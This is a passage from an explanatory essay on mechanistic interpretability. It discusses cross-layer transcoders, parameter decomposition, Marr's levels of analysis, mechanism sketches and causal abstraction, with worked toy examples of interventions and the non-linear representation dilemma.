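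But merging them can hide other causes. In the graph from the separate transcoders, the "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other through later layers. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the cross-layer graph does not show this exchange, and that the graph misrepresents the mechanism if the exchange also happens in the model. Because each cross-layer feature spans many layers, some of the "Copenhagen" contributions come before a "Denmark" contribution and others come after it, so neither feature as a whole is upstream of the other.

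Better predictions from a cross-layer transcoder don't establish whether the original model has cross-layer parts. In the 18-layer language model, the cross-layer version matched the original more often than the separate transcoders did. For an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar accuracy for the two designs. Both did well when they replaced only late layers and worse when they replaced every layer for every patch of the image. The cross-layer design was still useful there because it explicitly quantifies a feature's contribution to each later layer, but that figure describes the replacement and has to be checked in the original model.

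### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights instead of its activity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all the weights as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of components. Each component is a full set of weights, most of which can be zero. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might correspond to one component, even if the neurons involved are in several layers.

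The components must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it uses few layers and few independent directions within each layer. For each input, the researchers estimate how much every component matters to the output, add up only the most important ones and run the network with the resulting weights. Training brings this reduced network's output closer to the original's.

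They tested the method on small networks in which they knew what the components should be. One network received 100 numbers and had to compute x + max(0, x) for each. It had two MLPs of 25 neurons each, so it had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Most of the resulting components computed a single function, using neurons from both layers much as the original network did. More components computed two functions than in a version with a single MLP.

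This is good evidence that the method can recover a part that spans two layers. However, each function needs only one non-linear step, so the two MLPs can compute their shares in parallel. The experiment therefore tests joint contributions but doesn't show whether the method can separate the steps of a chain.

Storing a full set of weights for every component takes a lot of memory, and components in later versions are less able to span layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses smaller pieces of the simplest kind, each a table of weights that measures how far a vector points in one direction and adds a proportional amount in another. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced this version, still describes the ideal component as spanning as few of the network's weight tables as possible,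 which allows it to span more than one.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 tables of weights into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever in use and 205 mattered on average at each position in a text. They also used a stricter test for unimportant pieces, in which removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Training searched for the combinations that changed it most. The result withstood a short search of this kind fairly well but not a long one.

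Each of these pieces lies in a single table, so none spans two layers. Researchers have to group pieces afterwards to get a larger component. Bushnaq and colleagues provide a method for this but seldom used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces individually. They found pieces that span several attention heads in the same layer, including some that together carry information from the previous token. The evidence that parameter decomposition can find cross-layer components therefore still comes mostly from small artificial networks.

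### When a tool merges a chain

The main doubt about cross-layer tools is that they may combine steps the model carries out separately. Suppose layer 3 turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and layer 4 turns "Texas" into "United States". Since the three always occur together, a cross-layer feature could read "Dallas" at layer 3 and write "Texas" there and "United States" at layer 4. It would reproduce both layers' outputs perfectly. But the resulting graph would show "Texas" and "United States" as separate effects of "Dallas", with no link between them. Suppressing "Texas" in the model would remove "United States", but according to the graph, "United States" would remain.

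The training penalty can favour this mistake. Ameisen and colleagues base the penalty for an active feature on the length of all its output vectors joined into one. If the merged feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, whereas the lengths for two separate features would total 2. The penalty also levels off for large values, so further writing by an active feature adds even less to it. The original crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths layer by layer, so one feature in two layers incurs the same penalty as two features. Merging them still helps, because it leaves room in the dictionary for something else.

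*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this failure in a small network that computes a logical function through known steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. The true steps in those models are unknown, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which account is wrong.

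Parameter decomposition avoids part of this problem. Its components add up to the original weights, so layer 4 still reads what layer 3 wrote and the intermediate step still occurs. But it could put both steps in one component. The method aims for few components, so one is better than two if the model never uses the weights for "Dallas to Texas" without those for "Texas to United States". If Houston also leads to "Texas", the model uses the second step without the first, which is a reason to keep the second step separate.

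Defenders of cross-layer transcoders can reply that readers often want repeated features merged. Seven "Copenhagen" features in a row add little to an explanation, and a per-layer graph can lose the whole path if the tool misses one of them. The penalty also does not remove every intermediate step. The Dallas graph came from a cross-layer transcoder and still included "Texas", and the swap with "California" supported that step.

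This is a good defence of the tools as a source of hypotheses. A chain can also be a single component of something larger, with its links as components one level down, so treating it as one item isn't always a mistake. It is a mistake when the merged description leads to a wrong prediction about what happens if someone interrupts the chain.

### Interventions that tell the cases apart

Ablating layer 3's contribution turns off the unit in layer 5 under all the possibilities, so it can't distinguish them, but two more selective experiments can. In the first, the researcher removes layer 3's contribution from the stream that layer 4 reads but leaves it in the stream that layer 5 reads. In the second, layer 4 reads the normal stream, but the researcher removes what layer 4 adds along the "Texas" direction. The table shows how much "Texas" layer 5 then reads, compared with 1.1 in a normal run.

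| How the model produces 1.1 | Layer 3's contribution hidden from layer 4 | Layer 4's contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint: the layers add 0.6 and 0.5 independently | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Amplified: layer 3 adds 0.6 and layer 4 adds five-sixths of it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copied forward: layer 3 adds 1.1 and layer 4 adds nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chain: layer 3 writes "Dallas" and layer 4 turns it into 1.1 of "Texas" | 0 | 0 |

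Only the first row describes a step that the two layers share in parallel. Real cases may fall between the rows. If layer 4 adds 0.3 on its own evidence and 0.2 because of what it reads from layer 3, the first experiment gives 0.9. Csordás and colleagues measured the relative change in what a later layer adds when an earlier one is missing. This measure would be 0 for the joint case, 0.4 for this mixture and 1 for pure amplification. They applied it to whole layers, but here it must be applied to one direction at a time.

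As with other ablations, replacing layer 3's contribution with its value on a similar text that doesn't involve Texas would be safer than setting it to zero. Testing features one at a time can also fail. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single cross-layer feature had no effect for most features, which it attributes to redundancy. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B.

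The usual test of cross-layer transcoder graphs doesn't resolve this question. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. To insert "Texas" into a text about something else, they would fix the two contributions at 0.6 and 0.5. Layer 5 would receive 1.1 whether layer 4 normally works independently or amplifies layer 3, because layer 4's output is fixed and can't respond to layer 3.

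They do this to avoid counting an effect twice. Suppose a researcher instead adds 0.6 at layer 3 and 0.5 at layer 4 and lets both layers run normally. If layer 4 is an amplifier, it reads the 0.6 and adds 0.5 of its own, for a total of 1.6. If it works independently, it adds nothing, because the text contains no evidence of Texas, and the total is 1.1. Double counting distorts a measurement of the whole feature's effect, but a researcher can look for it to tell whether the feature is one shared step or a chain.

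## Is the algorithm a higher mechanistic level, or a description of the same mechanism?

Two layers that jointly identify Texas carry out one step of an algorithm, and it is natural to picture that step as above the layers. This could mean that the algorithm is a higher mechanistic level, with the layers' activities as its components, or that it is a more abstract description of those same activities that doesn't mention layers or neurons. The difference matters for experiments because a researcher can look for a component by interfering with one part of a network, but has to match a step of an algorithm to everything that carries it out.

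### Marr's three levels

The vision neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis in 1982. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrates them with a cash register.

- The computational level concerns what the register does, which is to add.
- The algorithmic level concerns how it represents numbers and what steps it follows. With decimal digits, it can add 89 and 12 by starting on the right. 9 + 2 makes 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1, and 8 + 1 + 1 makes 10, which gives 101. Roman numerals would need different steps.
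- The implementation level concerns the physical parts that do this, such as mechanical parts or silicon circuits.

Craver argues that the computation, the algorithm and the hardware are three descriptions of one whole system. The same register adds, carries digits and switches currents. He says the hardware realizes the algorithm, which in the right context realizes the computation. On most accounts of realization, one object has both the realizing and the realized property, and the realized property can't differ unless the realizing one does too. A register that worked in Roman numerals would need different circuits or different settings, but two registers with different circuits could follow the same algorithm.

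One algorithm can serve different computations depending on its context. Craver's example is that subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing. A device that subtracts 2 from 5 to get 3 is also dividing 100,000 by 100 to get 1,000, if its users treat the numbers as exponents of 10.

Mechanistic levels, by contrast, relate a whole to one of its parts. Carrying a digit is part of adding 89 and 12, but the whole decimal algorithm is not. As Craver points out, the algorithm isn't located inside the computation, isn't one of its stages, and doesn't work with other parts to produce it.

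The two relations are easy to confuse because a mechanism's parts together realize what the mechanism does. Craver borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who found a cookbook that claimed microwaves excite the molecules in soup, which then heat it by rubbing together. In fact, the average energy of the molecules' motion realizes the soup's temperature and does not cause it. No single molecule realizes the temperature, and one molecule could speed up while the temperature stayed the same. Likewise, a single layer that contributes to "Austin" is a component of the forward pass, while all the contributing layers, organised as they are, realize the model's answering "Austin".

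In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook describe Marr's levels as kinds of question that investigators ask, not divisions in the thing they investigate. They distinguish realization between states of the world from realization between theories, and hold that Marr's levels are related in the second way. Craver's account of realization is closer to the first, since he takes it to relate properties of the system. The hardware is not part of the algorithm on either account.

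### Sketches or a second hierarchy

An algorithm does have parts, which are its steps. Carrying a digit is a component of adding, and comparing two digits might be a component of some other operation. So even if the algorithm as a whole is not at a higher level than the hardware, we still have to ask whether its steps belong in the same hierarchy as neurons and heads.

Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities, without saying which parts of the brain have them. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, call such an analysis a sketch of a mechanism because it omits some of the structure. Once researchers fill in what is missing, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing the paper, adds that psychology therefore describes aspects of the same mechanisms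 as neuroscience. For a transformer, "mark each word with the one before it, then find the matching mark" would be a sketch, and naming the two attention heads that do this would start to complete it.

*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind this view. Every activity needs an object that performs it, so an explanation that lists only activities leaves out something the behaviour depends on. Critics such as Weiskopf and Shapiro accept that activities need objects but deny that every explanation has to mention them. One reason is that very different objects can perform the same activities.

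Another reason comes from a 1969 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a particular number had been on it. They took equally long whether the answer was yes or no. If they had stopped at the first match, "yes" answers should have been faster on average, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list before responding. Checking the whole list explains why the times were equal, and adding facts about neurons would not improve that explanation.

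Rumana proposes a compromise in which the sketch argument holds for a complete explanation of one particular piece of behaviour, but not for explanations of general types of behaviour. The argument also has difficulty with questions about why one thing happened rather than another. This seems right for networks too. To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", it may be enough to say that the model identified Texas, but a full account of how it produced "Austin" has to name the parts that produced it.

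Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, raise a different difficulty. Computers consist of processors and memory, which consist of registers and circuits, which consist of logic gates. Each step goes from a whole to its parts. But a logic gate works on the digits 0 and 1, and a computer might implement 0 as any voltage from 0 to 5 volts and 1 as any from 5 to 10. The voltages are not parts of the digits. Implementation maps the states of an abstract system to groups of physical states, so a step from digits to voltages doesn't lead down a mechanistic hierarchy.

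They set out two ways to deal with this:

| | One hierarchy | Two hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| Where computational properties belong | At the same levels as the physical properties that implement them | In a hierarchy of their own |
| What implementation links | Two kinds of property at one level | Items in the two hierarchies, whose levels need not line up |
| View of computational explanation that fits best | A sketch of a mechanism | A complete explanation in its own right |

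The one-hierarchy view is simpler, since there is only one system to take apart. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir object that if a computational description is just a partial physical description, it is unnecessary once the physical one is complete. The two-hierarchy view avoids this problem and makes it easy to say that a brain and a computer run the same algorithm, because one computational hierarchy can map onto several physical ones.

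Neither advantage is decisive. People sometimes leave out details they know, for example to show what different systems have in common, and a description with little detail can be true of both a brain and a computer. A more serious problem for the one-hierarchy view is that leaving out detail doesn't produce digits. If we ignore the size, weight and colour of a transistor, we are left with a voltage, and we still need a rule that counts 5 to 10 volts as 1.

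Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir test the two views on Q-learning, an algorithm for learning which of several actions pays best. It stores a value for each action and updates it after each try:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate. If an action has the value 4 and brings a reward of 10, and α is 0.5, its new value is 7. Neuroscientists have looked for counterparts of these quantities in the brain, often searching for the learning rate without having a well-supported counterpart for the larger calculation it belongs to. Someone taking a mechanism apart would identify the larger part first, so this practice favours two hierarchies. But researchers also use findings about the brain to choose between algorithms, and this close connection favours one hierarchy. For example, evidence that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values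 of actions counts in favour of Q-learning over algorithms that learn the probabilities of choices directly.

They conclude that both views remain possible, but that scientific practice doesn't fit the idea that computational models are merely partial descriptions. Tai and colleagues biased an animal's choices by stimulating neurons in its striatum. They described the stimulation as mimicking a change in the value of an action, although the causal result was complete without that description. The example shows that the algorithm helps researchers understand the result. A defender of sketches can accept that, since a sketch may be useful because it leaves things out.

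For a trained network, the two views differ less than they seem to. Neither treats the algorithm as an extra physical part or as a larger whole that contains the network, and both need a rule that maps patterns of activity to values of the algorithm's variables.

### What interpretability researchers mean by levels of abstraction

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply Marr's framework to neural networks. Within the implementation level, they distinguish further "levels of abstraction", such as neurons, circuits, modules and the paths that representations follow. An explanation at one of these levels can ignore details at the others. Some accounts of how language models recall facts, for example, describe what whole sub-modules do without mentioning neurons. In a footnote, they warn against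 equating levels of abstraction with levels of physical organisation (scale in space and time) or with Marr's levels, and call them "orthogonal".

The warning is sound, and Vilas and colleagues separate abstraction from composition in their definition, but some of their examples mix the two. The same passage describes neurons and layers as "composing" the sub-modules, which is a relation between parts and wholes. Moving from neurons to modules therefore changes two things, because the explanation refers to larger units and also leaves out what is inside them. Another of their examples, the switch from neurons to directions in activation space, changes only the description. It describes the same layer's activity in different terms, and a direction is neither a part of a neuron nor a whole made of complete neurons.

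Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers often find a neuron or circuit that affects a behaviour without saying what it does. The result is a list of parts without activities, which is incomplete in the opposite way to an algorithm without parts, which Piccinini and Craver would call a sketch. Vilas and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues on factual recall, which found that locating a fact in the middle MLPs of a GPT model did not guarantee that changing those MLPs would edit the fact successfully.

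*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* uses Marr's levels to sort research tools and claims. Behavioural studies mostly address the computational level, and studies of circuits the implementation level. For a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, three claims could be:

- The model can complete sentences grammatically (computational).
- It finds the subject, identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the matching form of the verb (algorithmic).
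- A particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural (implementation).

This sorting doesn't depend on parts and wholes, since the neurons in the last claim carry out a step named in the second but are not a smaller step inside it. In a later, less careful passage, He et al. argue that behaviour emerges from the organisation of neurons and circuits, so researchers should study it first at the computational level. They compare this to flocking, which researchers have to study in a group because a single bird would not reveal rules such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours. But moving from a flock to one bird is moving from a whole to a part, whereas moving from Marr's computational level to his implementation level changes the question asked about the same system.

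One can ask all of Marr's questions about a single bird: which heading it works out, by what rule, and with which nerve cells. One can also ask them about a whole model or about one of its heads. The table applies them to the example in which two heads continue "red kite over red" with "kite".

| | What does it compute? | By what steps? | In which parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction | The word that followed the current word earlier | Mark each position with the previous word, find the matching mark, copy the word there | Two heads in different layers |
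| The later head's attention | The position whose mark matches the current word | Form the query and keys, compare them, turn the scores into shares | The head's tables of weights |

Moving down the table goes from a whole to one of its components, while moving right keeps the same object and changes only the question. The two directions are easy to confuse because how a whole does something is largely a matter of what its parts do. For example, "find the matching mark" is a step in the first row and is what the head computes in the second.

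### Matching an algorithm to a network

If a mapping relates an algorithm to a network, researchers need a way to tell a good mapping from a bad one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a formal test in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models, each made up of variables and rules that set one variable's value from the values of others. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), any algorithm can take this form.

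In the basic version of the test, the researcher assigns each algorithm variable X its own group of network variables, Π(X), so that no network variable belongs to two groups. Some can be left over. A function π then translates the values in each group into a value of X. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions agree, which means that these two procedures always give the same result:

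1. Set the group Π(X) to some values, run the rest of the network, and translate the outcome.
2. Translate those values into a value of X, set X to it in the algorithm, and run the rest of the algorithm.

In an interchange intervention, the new values come from a run on another input, as in patching.

An algorithm can add three numbers as (a + b) + c by first computing S = a + b and then S + c. Suppose a network splits S across two layers. Neuron u in layer 1 has the value ⅔(a + b), and neuron v in layer 2 has the value ⅓(a + b), which it computes from a and b, not from u. The network also carries c unchanged, and its last layer outputs u + v + c. The group for S is {u, v}, and the translation is S = u + v.

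With the base input 1, 2, 3, S is 3 and the output is 6. With the second input 4, 5, 7, S is 9. If we set S to 9 while the algorithm runs on the base input, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12, and the network should do the same.

| Values taken from the second run | u | v | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| u only | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| v only | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| u and v | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

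Only setting both shares together gives 12. A researcher who matched S with u alone would take u = 6 to mean S = 9 and expect 12, but get 10. A researcher who matched S with v alone would also expect 12, but get 8. Someone who tested one layer at a time could therefore conclude that the network doesn't compute a + b. Changing only one share also creates a state that never occurs in an ordinary run, where u is always twice v.

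If v were instead always half of u, as in the amplifying layers discussed earlier, setting u to 6 would raise v to 3 and the output to 12. Then u alone would be a good match for S. So the right group depends on how the layers affect one another, and the definition doesn't require the group to lie in one layer.

This network contains both the realization relation between Marr's levels and the part-whole relation between mechanistic levels. Layer 1's share is one part of what holds the sum. The two shares, 6 and 3, together realize S = 9, and S does not act on the output in addition to them. Computing S is a component of computing the total, both in the algorithm and in the network. The algorithm therefore has levels of its own, but it isn't one mechanistic level above the neurons.

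Interventions can also distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. The algorithm a + (b + c) computes T = b + c first. In the second run T is 12, so inserting it into the base run should give 1 + 12 = 13. But in this network, inserting any combination of u, v and c from the second run gives only 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16. The values of u, v and c don't determine b + c, since they are the same for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, although b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

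The choice is harder for a different network, one that carries a, b and c unchanged to its last layer and adds all three at once. The group {a, b} can be matched to S, because inserting 4 and 5 gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The group {b, c} can be matched to T, because inserting 5 and 7 gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Both algorithms match the network, though it does neither addition first. Méloux and colleagues have also shown that many algorithms can match the same network.

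Real models seldom match any simple algorithm exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the goal for large models as approximate causal abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues measure the approximation by interchange intervention accuracy, which is roughly the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Requiring a separate group of neurons for each feature is also too strict if features overlap. In the earlier example, "Texas" and the rhyme feature contributed (2, 1) and (1, 2) to the same two neurons, so neither neuron belongs to just one feature. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to such cases. The researcher translates the neurons' activity into new coordinates, here the strengths of "Texas" and the rhyme feature, then changes one of them and translates back. Setting "Texas" to 0 turns (3, 3) into (1, 2) and leaves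 the rhyme feature unchanged.

### When every algorithm fits

How much such a match shows depends on which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if any reversible translation is allowed.

The result depends largely on two of these assumptions. Input-injectivity means that different inputs produce different activity in the hidden layers. Output-surjectivity means that some activity in those layers leads to each possible output. A powerful enough translation can then recover the input from the hidden activity and compute S itself. After S has changed, the translation can produce hidden activity that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The translation does the algorithm's calculation, and the network needs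 only to preserve the input and be able to produce the output.

The network with u and v fails the first assumption because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same activity. No translation, however complicated, could therefore recover b + c from that activity. A language model has thousands of numbers at each position, so it is much less likely to lose a distinction completely.

Sutter and colleagues backed up the proof with experiments on a task from Geiger and colleagues, in which a small network compares items for equality and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues had found the first layer easier to match with the algorithms they tested. With more powerful translations, this difference between layers vanished, and even networks with random weights reached more than 80% accuracy.

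They then tested Pythia language models on the task of identifying the indirect object. In randomly initialised models, the translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm. A network with random weights has not learned to find names, so its perfect score is clear evidence that high accuracy can come from the translation alone.

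The result is a problem for the view that running an algorithm is just a matter of mapping. The sketch view partly avoids this problem, because completing a sketch means finding parts of the network that perform the algorithm's steps. A mapping that performs the steps itself is not part of the network, just as a calculator program that a language model consults is not part of the model. But it is hard in practice to distinguish such a mapping from one that only describes the network, since describing any feature spread over several neurons requires some mapping.

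One possible restriction is to allow only separate groups of neurons, as in the basic version of the test. This fits the hypothesis that neurons have a special status in how networks store information, but it rules out overlapping features. A looser and more common restriction allows only linear translations, like the one that separated "Texas" from the rhyme. Sutter and colleagues report that their result doesn't arise for linear translations. But a linear method will miss anything a network stores non-linearly, and they cite several studies that found such cases. The dilemma in their title is the choice between linear translations, which may miss real structure, and unrestricted ones, which can find structure that isn't there.

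An intermediate option is to allow non-linear translations but weigh their accuracy against their complexity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that balance, but their experiments suggest a practical check. As the Pythia models trained, simpler translations became sufficient for a perfect match. So a researcher could report how complex a translation had to be and run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search found an equally accurate translation there, that accuracy would not be evidence of anything the model had learned.

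The matching condition that Craver, Glennan and Povich set for components suggests another restriction, which is to accept only interventions that stay within the normal range. Without it, a free translation may use hidden activity that no ordinary input produces, as long as that activity leads to the required output. The restriction would also rule out some useful experiments.

Even the strictest of these rules would not always single out one algorithm. The network that adds a, b and c all at once passed the test for both orders of addition, even though that test used only plain groups of neurons and ordinary values. To show that a network adds a and b first, a researcher would also have to find a point in the forward pass where it holds their sum and no longer uses the two numbers separately.
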